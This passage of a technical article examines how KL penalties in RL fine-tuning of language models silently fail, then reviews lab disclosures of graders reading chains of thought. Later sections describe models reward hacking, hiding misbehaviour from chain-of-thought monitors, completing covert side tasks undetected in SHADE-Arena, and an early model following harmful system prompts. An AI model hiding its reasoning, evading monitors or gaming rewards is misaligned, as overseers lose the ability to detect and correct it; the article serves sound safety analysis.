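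The KL metric disappears along with the reference model. Hugging Face's 2026 code runs the reference pass only if β isn't exactly zero, and it can't compute the divergence without that pass. A team that left the penalty out on purpose can still measure drift by running saved rollouts through the starting model every few hundred steps. It could also set β to something like 0.00000001, which has almost no effect on training but makes TRL load the reference model and log the divergence. The run then loses the memory and time savings of a zero β.

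TRL is stricter about one related mistake. If a user enables reference model updates during training while β is zero, the trainer raises an error saying there is nothing to update. It also does not allow these updates to be combined with adapters. Without these checks, either setting could silently have no effect.

### Resuming a run

A long run may restart many times, and each restart has to restore the safety terms as well as the policy. In *PPO cur_kl_coeff is not restored*, a forum thread about the general RL library RLlib, a user who resumed PPO training from a checkpoint found that the KL coefficient had reset to its initial value. A respondent said the library should have restored it, and the user filed an issue.

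This case involved the coefficient, not the reference model, and the user was training an agent in a simulator. But a language model run that adjusts β automatically could fail in the same way. If the controller had raised β from 0.02 to 0.1, a restart at 0.02 would cut the penalty to a fifth of its strength until the controller raised β again. The checkpoint should include the current β, and the resumed run should log the restored value before the first update.

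An engineer resuming a run could easily load the latest checkpoint as the reference model by mistake. In the forum thread *PPOTrainer + LoRA and Continued Training*, a user who wants to continue a PPO run loads the policy and the reference model on separate lines. If both lines used the checkpoint's path, the KL penalty would not measure any drift from before the restart. A similar mistake is possible with the current TRL trainer. If an engineer resumes by passing the checkpoint in as the model, the recorded path used to load the reference points to the checkpoint. With an adapter, the trainer would copy the partly trained adapter into `ref`. The older method of switching the adapter off returned the same base model after every restart.

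In either case, the KL curve would fall to zero at the restart and climb again, just as it does after a planned reset. Only the declaration shows whether the reset was planned. The fix is to build the reference model from the original starting model and load the checkpoint only into the policy.

Runs with planned resets of the reference model need to save the current reference model in their checkpoints. If the team reset it at step 1,000 and the run stops at step 1,200, the resumed run needs the reference model from step 1,000. If the checkpoint doesn't include that model, the trainer may reload the original one, and the divergence will jump upwards.

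### Other possible faults

The faults below are possible given how trainers work, but the descriptions don't come from reported incidents.

| Possible fault | How it could happen | Likely KL curve | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy and reference share memory | The code writes `ref = policy`, or makes a copy that still uses the same weights | Exactly zero throughout | Make a full copy |
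| The optimiser trains the reference model | The code gives the optimiser both models' weights and lets gradients reach the reference | Too low | Give the optimiser only the policy's weights, and run the reference pass without gradients |
| A GPU holds the wrong part of the reference weights | Loading or splitting goes wrong on one machine | Above zero at the start, perhaps on only some GPUs | Reload the reference model and compare GPUs on the same text |
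| Merging changes the base weights | The trainer repeatedly adds the adapter to the base model and subtracts it again | Slightly wrong | Restore the base weights from a saved copy |

TRL pull request 2057 added a check to three trainers (RLOO, PPOv2 and Online DPO) that raises an error if the policy and the reference model are the same object. Two different objects can still share weights, so a full check compares the memory addresses of the weights.

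Accidentally training the reference model is harder to spot, because the penalty still appears to work. If the KL term is in the loss and gradients reach both models, the optimiser can lower the loss by moving the reference model towards the policy. The divergence then stays small while both models drift. Hugging Face's trainer prevents this by running the reference pass with gradients turned off.

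Averaging can hide a fault on a single GPU. Suppose each of 64 GPUs has a full reference model and one loaded the wrong weights, so its divergence starts at 2 instead of 0. The average over all 64 is only 0.03, which a reader might dismiss as rounding error. Logging the highest value on any GPU as well as the average would expose the fault.

Merging an adapter into the base weights can change them because of rounding. To send an adapter-trained model to vLLM, the method in TRL pull request 2818 adds the adapter to the base weights and subtracts it afterwards. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1.0 gives 1.0, because the format has no closer value. Subtracting 0.003 then gives about 0.996. This also changes the reference model if the trainer gets it by switching the adapter off. Each error is tiny, and whether they add up to a meaningful shift depends on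 the model and the number format.

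## KL penalties that are logged but do not restrain the policy

A run can have the right β and the right reference model, log an accurate KL curve, and still have no working penalty. The curve shows the value of the KL estimate, but training uses only its gradient, which is how the estimate changes when the weights change. An estimate can be correct on average and still have the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) finds such mistakes in open-source projects such as TRL and open-instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

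### Differentiating k1, k2 and k3

The KL divergence is an average over text that the policy itself writes. Changing the weights changes the log-probabilities inside the average, and it also changes which tokens the policy samples. For a single choice of token, the full gradient is

∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[log(π_θ/π_ref) · ∇log π_θ]

The derivation also produces a second term, E[∇log π_θ], which is always zero because it is the gradient of the sum of the policy's probabilities, and that sum is one whatever the weights are.

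When a trainer puts an estimate in the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed data. It differentiates the formula and ignores the effect of the weights on sampling. On freshly sampled tokens, with r = π_ref/π_θ as before, this gives:

- k1: ∇log π_θ, which averages to zero.
- k2: log(π_θ/π_ref) · ∇log π_θ, which averages to the true gradient.
- k3: (1 − r) · ∇log π_θ, which averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π_θ), the divergence with the two models swapped.

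When the penalty is in the reward, the trainer multiplies the KL estimate by ∇log π_θ instead of differentiating it. For k1 this gives log(π_θ/π_ref) · ∇log π_θ, which is also the gradient of k2 when k2 is in the loss. Liu and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent on fresh samples.

In a small example, the policy chooses between tokens A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. A single number z, called a logit, sets the policy's probabilities, and raising z makes A more likely. The KL divergence is 0.368 and its true gradient with respect to z is 0.198. Because the gradient is positive, the optimiser lowers z, which moves the policy back towards the reference.

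| Estimator and place | Gradient if A is sampled (90%) | Gradient if B is sampled (10%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the loss | 0.100 | −0.900 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.059 | 1.449 | 0.198 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.044 | 3.600 | 0.400 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.059 | 1.449 | 0.198 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.014 | −2.152 | −0.202 |

With k1 in the loss, π_ref has no effect on the gradient, so the penalty would push the weights in the same way with any other reference model.

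The last row is worse than no penalty because its sign is wrong. The policy already produces B less often than the reference does, so k3 is large for B (2.39) and small for A (0.14). Subtracting k3 from the reward therefore penalizes B more than A, which makes B even rarer and moves the policy further from the reference.

With k1 in the loss, a test that checks only whether the KL term has a nonzero gradient will usually pass, because sampling noise makes the gradient nonzero in most batches. In a batch of ten samples, the average gradient is 0.1 if all ten are As, which moves the policy towards the reference, and −0.1 if eight are As and two are Bs, which moves it away. Over 10,000 independent samples, the average would typically be within about 0.003 of zero, compared with 0.198 for a working penalty.

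The β-doubling test in the first row of the sample declaration would also pass, because the value of the loss is right. To catch this fault, the test has to compare gradients, either averaged over many samples or calculated exactly on a small example.

Reusing a batch makes k1 in the loss harmful, because the term then pushes the policy further from the version that generated the batch, in whichever direction the policy has already moved. Suppose the trainer samples token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1, and the first update raises A's probability to 0.95. On the same samples, the average gradient of k1 with respect to A's logit is now −0.05, so the next update raises A further. If the first update had instead lowered A to 0.85, the gradient would be +0.05 and the next update would lower A further.

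This fault is easy to introduce. Lambert's sample code for monitoring KL subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities from the policy's, which gives k1, a reasonable choice for a chart. If an engineer multiplied the same variable by β and added it to the loss, the penalty would do nothing even though the chart would still be correct.

Library settings allow the same mistake. For a correct gradient in OpenRLHF, Shah and colleagues recommend the `k1` estimator and warn against setting `use_kl_loss`. For verl, they recommend `use_kl_in_reward` with the penalty type `kl`, verl's name for k1. A reviewer therefore has to check the estimator setting together with the one that decides whether the penalty goes into the reward or the loss.

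### Training runs with k1 in the loss

Four research groups have trained models with k1 in the loss, and none found that it worked as a penalty.

Liu and colleagues ran GRPO on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, sampling eight responses to each prompt and making one update per batch. They set β to 0.5, more than ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Even so, the training curves with k1 in the loss were nearly indistinguishable from those with no penalty. With k2 or k3 in the loss, the reward rose less, as it should when a strong penalty is working.

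Tang and Munos first used a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, where they could compute the exact gradient. They started the policy away from the reference and trained it only to reduce the divergence. With k1 in the loss, the divergence increased, probably because the noise made the weights wander. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems and compared how much reward each method earned for a given amount of drift from the reference. The runs with k1 in the loss drifted the most for the reward they earned, whatever the value of β.

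Shah and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with five responses per prompt and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable for Llama at three of the four values of β and for Qwen at some |
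| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Wrong, but still pulls towards the reference | Stable |

When training with k1 in the loss stayed stable, the model performed about as well as one trained without a penalty, so a stable run is not evidence that the penalty is working. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to bias and variance. In the two-token example, the deduction pushes the policy the wrong way, which suggests a more specific cause.

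They also tested asynchronous training, in which the model that generates the rollouts lags several updates behind the one being trained. Many large runs work this way to save time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a number puzzle at lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates, with β at only 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty. Putting k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it, but putting k1 in the loss did not.

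In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens over several steps. They compared different KL estimators in the loss on Sudoku puzzles. With k1, the reward rose and then collapsed to zero, while the KL estimate fell far below zero and the gradient norm kept growing. With k2, the KL estimate and gradient norm stayed steady, and the reward ended highest. With k3, the reward stagnated, and the KL estimate and its gradient occasionally spiked to extreme values.

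These results carry over only partly to ordinary language models. Computing the exact probability of a response takes a lot of compute with a diffusion model, so the trainer approximated it with a lower bound. The proof that k1's gradient averages to zero assumes exact probabilities. With a lower bound, training might reduce the k1 term just by making the approximation worse, which would also drive the estimate below zero. k3 had a separate problem because the trainer applied k3's exponential to the whole response instead of to each token.

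The negative estimate is still a useful clue, because chance in a small batch can't explain a long stretch well below zero.

### When k3 in the loss is close enough

k3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, pulls the policy towards the reference model, but Tang and Munos argue that it does so by accident. They write a family of estimates with an adjustable number λ:

k_λ = log(π_θ/π_ref) + λ(π_ref/π_θ − 1)

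The part in brackets averages to zero, so every value of λ gives an unbiased estimate of the same divergence. Schulman added that part to reduce noise, and k3 is the case λ = 1. But when the trainer differentiates k_λ, the average gradient comes entirely from the part in brackets. At λ = 0, the penalty therefore has no average effect on the policy. At λ = 2, the gradient in the two-token example would be 0.8 instead of 0.4, although the KL curve would have the same average.

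The correct gradient multiplies ∇log π_θ by log(π_θ/π_ref), and k3 replaces this multiplier with 1 − π_ref/π_θ. The two are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference model. If the policy gives a token 10% more probability than the reference does, they are 0.095 and 0.091. If it gives the token ten times the reference's probability, they are 2.30 and 0.90, and k3's multiplier can never exceed 1. When the policy gives a token less probability than the reference does, k3's multiplier grows too fast in magnitude. At a tenth of the reference's probability, the correct multiplier is −2.30 and k3's is −9.

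The two penalties also lead to different policies. With the models swapped, the best policy no longer follows the exponential formula for π*. Tang and Munos give it as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ* − R(y))

where R(y) is the reward and λ* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model would use a certain exploit once in a million attempts, the exploit earns one more point of reward than an honest solution, and β is 0.1. Under the intended penalty, the best policy uses the exploit about 2% of the time. Under the swapped one, it uses it about 90% of the time.

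The swapped penalty is stricter in other cases. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one earns a point more, the intended penalty lets the worse response almost disappear, while the swapped penalty keeps it at about 5%. So k3 in the loss preserves what the reference model often does but is poor at preventing behaviour that the reference model almost never shows. Preventing that rare behaviour matters more for a safety term. The calculation treats the whole decision as one choice and describes the policy that training would eventually reach, so a short run might never find the exploit.

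The experiments mostly support k3 as a practical approximation. In Tang and Munos's Llama 8B runs, training with k3 in the loss earned about as much reward at a given divergence as training with the correct gradient. They think this is because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal. Liu and colleagues found that both k2 and k3 restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference and gave steadier rewards. They add that k3's weaker pull may suit a team that wants a looser constraint late in training.

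The approximation fails when the policy is far from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the k3 gradient barely reduced it.

k3 can be inaccurate on the tokens that matter even when the average divergence is low. In the exploit example, a policy that exploits 90% of the time gives that choice 900,000 times the reference model's probability, a log-ratio of about 13.7. k3's pull stops growing on tokens like this. Yet if the choice takes one token out of 1,000 and the others match the reference, the average log-ratio per token is only 0.014.

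Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward led to better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college-level science questions outside its training data. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The researchers couldn't explain the gap by the divergence or variety of the models' output. The results favor k1 in the reward, but they measure capability and don't show which version better prevents harmful drift. Lower values of β also generally gave better scores in their runs, and on a code-reasoning task the model did best with no penalty.

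k2 in the loss has a limitation of its own. The derivation above covers a single choice, but a response is a sequence in which each token affects what comes later. Tang and Munos point out that a loss computed token by token ignores this. If an early token leads the policy into text that the reference model would never write, the loss penalises the later tokens but doesn't discourage the early one for leading there. A penalty in the reward can account for it, because the trainer can charge each token for the divergence that follows. In the imitation experiment, gradients that included later tokens reduced the divergence faster.

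Using k1 in the loss is always a bug, and using k3 in the reward almost certainly is too. Using k3 in the loss is acceptable if the team chooses it knowingly, and the declaration should record, next to β, which estimator is used and whether it is in the reward or the loss. k1 in the reward is the better default for a run that may move far from its starting point, or where the main worry is behaviour the reference model almost never shows.

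### Corrections that go missing

The effect of the KL penalty also depends on its size relative to the reward term in the loss. If a bug makes the reward term 100 times too large and leaves the KL term unchanged, the result is much the same as dividing β by 100.

This can happen in the correction for differences between vLLM and the trainer. When vLLM generates the rollouts, it assigns slightly different probabilities to the same tokens than the trainer does, even with the same weights. *[GRPO] Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch* (LeonEricsson, 2025) added the correction to TRL. It multiplies the reward part of the loss by the trainer's probability divided by vLLM's, with a cap on large values.

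TRL can also hand the loss calculation to Liger-Kernel, a library of faster and more memory-efficient training code. Liger-Kernel's GRPO loss had no argument for the importance sampling ratio used in the correction. TRL computed and stored the ratio but never passed it on, and neither library raised an error. *Add vLLM importance sampling ratio support for GRPO loss* (yukiu00, 2026) reports that this made the gradient norm about 100 times larger than in TRL's own code. The bug affected anyone who turned on both `use_vllm` and `use_liger_kernel`.

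The pull request warns of unstable training and doesn't discuss the KL penalty. But in TRL the trainer applies the correction before adding the KL term, so losing the correction enlarges only the reward part. If the ratio was about 0.01, a run with β = 0.04 would have had roughly the same balance between reward and penalty as one with β = 0.0004, though its configuration would still list 0.04. Optimisers such as Adam make this worse because they rescale the gradient as a whole, so the step size would look ordinary while the penalty's share of it shrank.

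Liger-Kernel's maintainers merged the fix on 9 February 2026, the day yukiu00 proposed it. yukiu00 set the ratio to 0.01 and confirmed that the gradient norm fell by a factor of exactly 100. TRL needed a matching change to pass the ratio, so upgrading only one library would not have fixed the problem.

A bug like this changes the gradient norm, but people can only recognize the change if they know what the norm should be. A team that had always used Liger-Kernel would have had nothing to compare its gradient norm with. Running one batch through both code paths would have shown the difference immediately.

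TRL pull request 5413, *Skip redundant forward pass for on-policy vLLM importance sampling* (GJ98, 2026), was meant only to save time, but its first draft again dropped the same correction, without raising an error, for a type of loss called VESPO. The draft had moved the calculation of the ratio past the point where the trainer needs it for VESPO. A second commit fixed this by moving the calculation earlier.

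An automated reviewer then warned that when a run makes several updates on one batch, the new code could recompute the "old" log-probabilities at each update. The importance ratio would then always be 1, so clipping would never take effect. GJ98 added a commit that stores the log-probabilities from the first update and reuses them. The pull request was still open in April 2026, and there is no sign that the fault reached a release.

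GJ98 ran TRL's test file for the GRPO trainer and reported 90 passes. But the test that trains a model with the vLLM correction was one of seven that were skipped, because it needs a vLLM server and there wasn't one. A reviewer who looks only at the number of passing tests would miss this, so it's worth reading the list of skipped tests when a change affects a loss function.

A correction can also be present but far too small. A 2026 pull request to NVIDIA's NeMo RL training library describes a setting that multiplies together the trainer-to-generator probability ratios of all the tokens in a response. If the trainer's log-probabilities average 0.0005 lower than the generator's, a 9,000-token response gets a weight of about 0.011. The pull request estimates that weights near zero cut the effective learning rate by a factor of 10 to 50 on long responses. If the KL term doesn't get the same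 weight, the penalty becomes too strong relative to the reward. This is safer than losing the penalty, but the effective β still differs from the configured one.

### The wrong ratio in TRL's KL correction

TRL pull request 6594 concerns the option `use_bias_correction_kl`, which corrects the KL term by multiplying k3 by the importance ratio before adding it to the loss. Shah and colleagues note that this gives a correct gradient for the token-level divergence, even on reused batches, when each token has its own ratio.

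Multiplying by the importance ratio also corrects k3's gradient on a fresh batch, where every ratio equals 1 and the loss value doesn't change. The ratio still has a gradient, which adds k3 · ∇log π_θ to the original (1 − r) · ∇log π_θ. Since k3 is r − 1 − log r, the sum is −log r · ∇log π_θ, which is the gradient of k2. In the two-token example, the added term is −0.202, which brings k3's gradient from 0.400 down to the correct 0.198.

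The bug appears when the user also sets `importance_sampling_level` to `sequence`, which makes TRL use one importance ratio for a whole response. Bajaj (2026) reports in *Evaluation Blindness* that TRL then applied this ratio to the KL term of every token. According to Bajaj, a contributor found the error by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published formula.

Bajaj's formula for the ratio seems to be wrong in two respects. It divides the current policy's probability by the reference model's, and it takes the arithmetic mean over the response. In a Liger-Kernel pull request that describes TRL's calculation in detail, the denominator is instead the probability under the old policy, which generated the batch. EasyDeL, which has an option of the same name, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios by averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result.

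A check based on Bajaj's formula would report errors in correct code. On a fresh batch, the current and old policies are the same, so the correct ratio is 1 no matter how far the policy has moved from the reference.

The correction nearly disappears when the trainer uses one ratio per response. In a response of T tokens, each token contributes 1/T of the logarithm of the shared ratio, so the gradient that should correct k3 shrinks by a factor of T. For a response of 100 independent choices like the one in the two-token example, the average gradient per token is 0.398 instead of 0.198, almost the same as with no correction. This assumes that the trainer differentiates through the ratio, as the correction requires.

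On reused batches, the shared ratio can also average out large differences between tokens. If four tokens have ratios of 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, their geometric mean is 1, so TRL would leave all four KL terms unchanged, while the correct code would halve the first and double the last.

The consequences were probably modest, because on fresh samples an affected run had roughly the ordinary k3 penalty that many GRPO runs use on purpose. The bug corrupted KL gradients only in TRL runs that combined the sequence-level setting with a nonzero β and the bias-correction option, not in every run with the sequence-level setting, as Bajaj claims. It therefore had no effect on Hugging Face's GSPO recipe, where β is 0.

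Bajaj also claims that no measurement during training could have revealed the error unless someone compared the code with an outside specification. This is true of the usual metrics, because the loss on a fresh batch is identical with either ratio, and the reward and benchmark scores have no known correct values.

But other measurements would have worked, including an audit of the per-token ratios, which the paper lists in its summary of the case. During a run, the trainer could log the number that multiplies each token's KL term. On a reused batch, these numbers should differ between tokens whose probabilities have changed by different amounts, but with the bug they would all be the same. Before a run, a test could compare the average gradient with the exact one on a small example, where they clearly differ (0.398 against 0.198). By Bajaj's definitions, this makes the failure "incidental",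 meaning that a suitable measurement was available but not in use, although the paper classifies it as "structural", meaning that no available measurement could detect it.

Comparing Liger-Kernel with TRL also exposed the difference. Liger-Kernel used a separate ratio for each token, while TRL used one per response. A contributor noticed the mismatch, which Liger-Kernel's tests had missed, but treated TRL as the standard and opened a pull request to make Liger-Kernel match it. That change would have replaced the right calculation with the wrong one.

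Bajaj's claim is therefore partly right. A comparison can show that two programs disagree, but someone still has to derive the gradient the penalty should have. This takes a few lines of algebra for a single token but is harder for a whole response, because the exact correction on a reused batch multiplies all the token ratios together. Shah and colleagues warn that this product becomes very noisy for long responses. A team therefore has to choose an approximation, and should test its code against it.

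## Reward and grader faults reported by AI labs

Most of the faults described so far come from open-source libraries. AI labs keep their training code private, so outsiders learn about faults in it mainly when the labs disclose them. The incidents below involve rewards, graders and training data, and none is a confirmed case of a lab's KL penalty being off. In the oldest incident, the KL penalty was working and made the outcome worse.

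### The sign error of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human labelers compared possible continuations to train the reward model, and the trainer maximised its score, r, minus the KL penalty:

R = r − β·log(π_θ/π_ref)

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping all of R would usually produce incoherent text, because the policy would then earn reward for moving away from the reference model. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two flips probably cancelled out. With a plus sign in front of the penalty and a minus sign in front of the whole expression, the policy maximises

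−r − β·log(π_θ/π_ref)

The penalty then works as intended, and only the score is reversed. The best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(−r/β), so training favours the outputs that the reward model scores lowest among those the reference model could plausibly produce.

Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. With the sign flipped, explicit text earned the highest reward, and the model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

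A missing KL penalty would have been easier to notice. A model the team trained for positive sentiment without one wrote strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which anyone reading a sample would recognise as a failure. The model from the flipped run wrote fluent English. The run's KL curve probably looked normal too, because for this task the team used an automatic controller for β with a target of 10 nats, which works the same way regardless of the reward's sign. If the code logged the flipped score, the reward curve would also have risen as usual.

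The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt a run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker stop production. Labelers may well have seen the output getting worse. In the version of the system that collected labels during training, they typically returned their answers in about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). But in the setup that the paper describes, a labeler could only pick the best of four continuations, even if all four were explicit.

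### What a grader can do to the chain of thought

The recent disclosures are mostly about rules on what a grader may read. *CoT Monitoring* shows that such a rule protects a useful way to detect reward hacking. While training a frontier reasoning model, OpenAI used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to check the chains of thought for reward hacking in coding tasks. This monitor detected reward hacking much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

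If a grader penalizes signs of cheating in the reasoning, the policy can avoid the penalty by leaving the cheating out of it. A monitor might then find fewer problems even though the policy misbehaves as often as before.

Giving a grader access to the reasoning doesn't always create this pressure. A program that extracts a number and compares it with the right answer gives the same reward whatever the reasoning contains, even if it receives the whole transcript. But a language model that grades the whole transcript can easily favour some kinds of reasoning over others. The share of rollouts in which a grader had access to the reasoning is therefore an upper limit on the share in which the reasoning affected the reward.

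### Anthropic's exposures

Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety.)

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported an exception. A technical error had let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (rollouts). These came disproportionately from later in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Overseers would particularly want to see honest reasoning on such requests.

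In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed a much larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company had released only to selected customers. Reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes, and in some cases this code included preference models, which score whole responses. The error occurred in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, in office tasks, and in a small set of science and mathematics environments.

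The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the February system card had reported the smaller fault in Opus 4.6 but not the larger one. Anthropic gives the 8% figure for Mythos Preview but no separate figures for the other two models. Its description of the error doesn't cover how it arose or was found.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research offers an explanation that it labels as speculation. Many groups may build training environments in parallel, any of which can expose the reasoning by mistake, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking them all. Redwood also describes an earlier exposure, in Claude Opus 4, which seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning. No test of the code could have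 caught that exposure, since nobody had decided what the code was supposed to do.

Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work. Reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have been enough if the reader knew to look for reasoning, but the smaller error was too rare to find this way. Building a process to catch faulty environments before training might have taken a couple of person-weeks. Such a process could, for example, change only the reasoning and check whether the reward changes.

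### Whether the exposure changed Claude's reasoning

Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons. It considers it plausible that the exposure had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, and its tests gave mixed results.

SHADE-Arena tests whether a model, when instructed to, can carry out a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long chains of thought, earlier Claude models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. However, Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret over a long conversation. Anthropic also found that replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance. This suggests that the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words,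 but it doesn't rule out that the model left information out of its reasoning.

Opus 4.6 had already shown a larger change. With its reasoning turned on, it mentioned the secret side task in 26% of SHADE-Arena transcripts, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5, and it completed the side task undetected 18% of the time. The timing suggests the exposure as a likely cause, but Anthropic names two other possibilities. Both models learned early in training from reasoning that previous Claude models had written, and both sometimes write reasoning-like text in their answers, which graders are supposed to score. Redwood also doubts that the accidental exposures are the main reason Claude models reason less openly than OpenAI's. To separate these causes, Anthropic would need to repeat the training with the reasoning hidden and compare the results.

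Learning from earlier models also means fixing the code may not undo the damage. If one model learns to leave incriminating details out of its reasoning, and the next model is first trained to imitate its transcripts, the next model can pick up the habit even if no grader ever rewarded it for doing so.

Leakage into reward calculations also affected later Claude models. Webull, a trading platform with a news feed, reported that Anthropic estimated it at 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and described this as a lower bound. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists a section on the subject in the company's August 2026 risk report. New controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%, a threshold ten times the upper limit that Anthropic gave for the smaller error in Opus 4.6.

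### OpenAI's exposure

In its post about Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of this pressure. Redwood inferred this because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write about their intent to misbehave. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake, so a model's willingness to write about such intent is weak evidence that no grader has been reading its chain of thought.

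OpenAI scanned past training runs with a system it had built to detect chain-of-thought grading automatically. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the scan showed that language-model graders had been able to read the chain of thought in part of the RL training for several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the rollouts. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have substantially affected how well overseers can monitor the models.

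OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts, so access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the exposure had not affected the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and a steady score alone doesn't show whether the exposure had an effect, since the score might have risen without it.

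Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion but argues that this evidence can't exclude small effects that matter. Suppose the policy mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader gives a lower score only in those cases. With 1.5% of rollouts affected, that comes to 15 in a million. (Redwood's post puts the share at 150 in a million, which seems to be a slip in the arithmetic.) Neither piece of evidence would reveal this:

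- Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, which would hide a much smaller effect from access to the reasoning.
- The monitorability score would stay the same if the policy stopped mentioning such goals and otherwise reasoned as before.

Fifteen in a million can still be a lot of training because frontier runs are very large. Redwood supposes that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, and if the affected rollouts were of average length, the grader would have discouraged mentions of such goals in about 150 million tokens of training. Redwood thinks this may be more RL than in almost any published research on how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

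OpenAI had partly addressed this concern with experiments that deliberately applied pressure to chains of thought. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had, and none changed the properties the researchers measured. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but points out that other properties may change at different speeds. It would like to see similar experiments on whether a model occasionally mentions misaligned goals.

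To measure the grader better, Redwood suggests averaging the difference between its scores with and without access to the reasoning, then dividing by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This would estimate how much of the reward depends on the reasoning, whereas an agreement rate only shows that the effect is too small to notice.

Redwood says that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training taught them to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things. Even if it did, Redwood expects that the chain of thought would usually reveal an attempt to do damage. The main harm would be losing evidence about what the models are inclined to do, and later models that learn from their outputs could inherit the problem.

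These estimates depend partly on trust. OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but some claims still rest on evidence OpenAI has not shared. For example, OpenAI staff said they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but couldn't explain why. Redwood writes that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected the evidence in its own favour.

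### Safety data that went missing

A safety term in the training data can disappear without any change to the reward. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 often followed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up a model's role. In one test, an early version given the role of a dark-web shopping assistant looked for sellers of weapons-grade nuclear material.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that, while investigating this behaviour, Anthropic discovered it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. A missing dataset doesn't cause an error, because the trainer continues with the data it has. Simple refusal tests could also have missed the problem, since the worst behaviour consistently required a custom system prompt.

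Anthropic restored the dataset and made several other changes to its alignment training. The final model very rarely complied with such prompts. Anthropic doesn't think the omission was the only cause of the earlier compliance, and the other changes make it unclear how much restoring the dataset helped.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic attributes the findings largely, but not entirely, to the model's obedience to harmful system prompts, a problem Anthropic had not yet fixed. The company had no results from the same tests on the final model. It concluded from similar scenarios of its own that the behaviour was now roughly in line with that of other deployed models.

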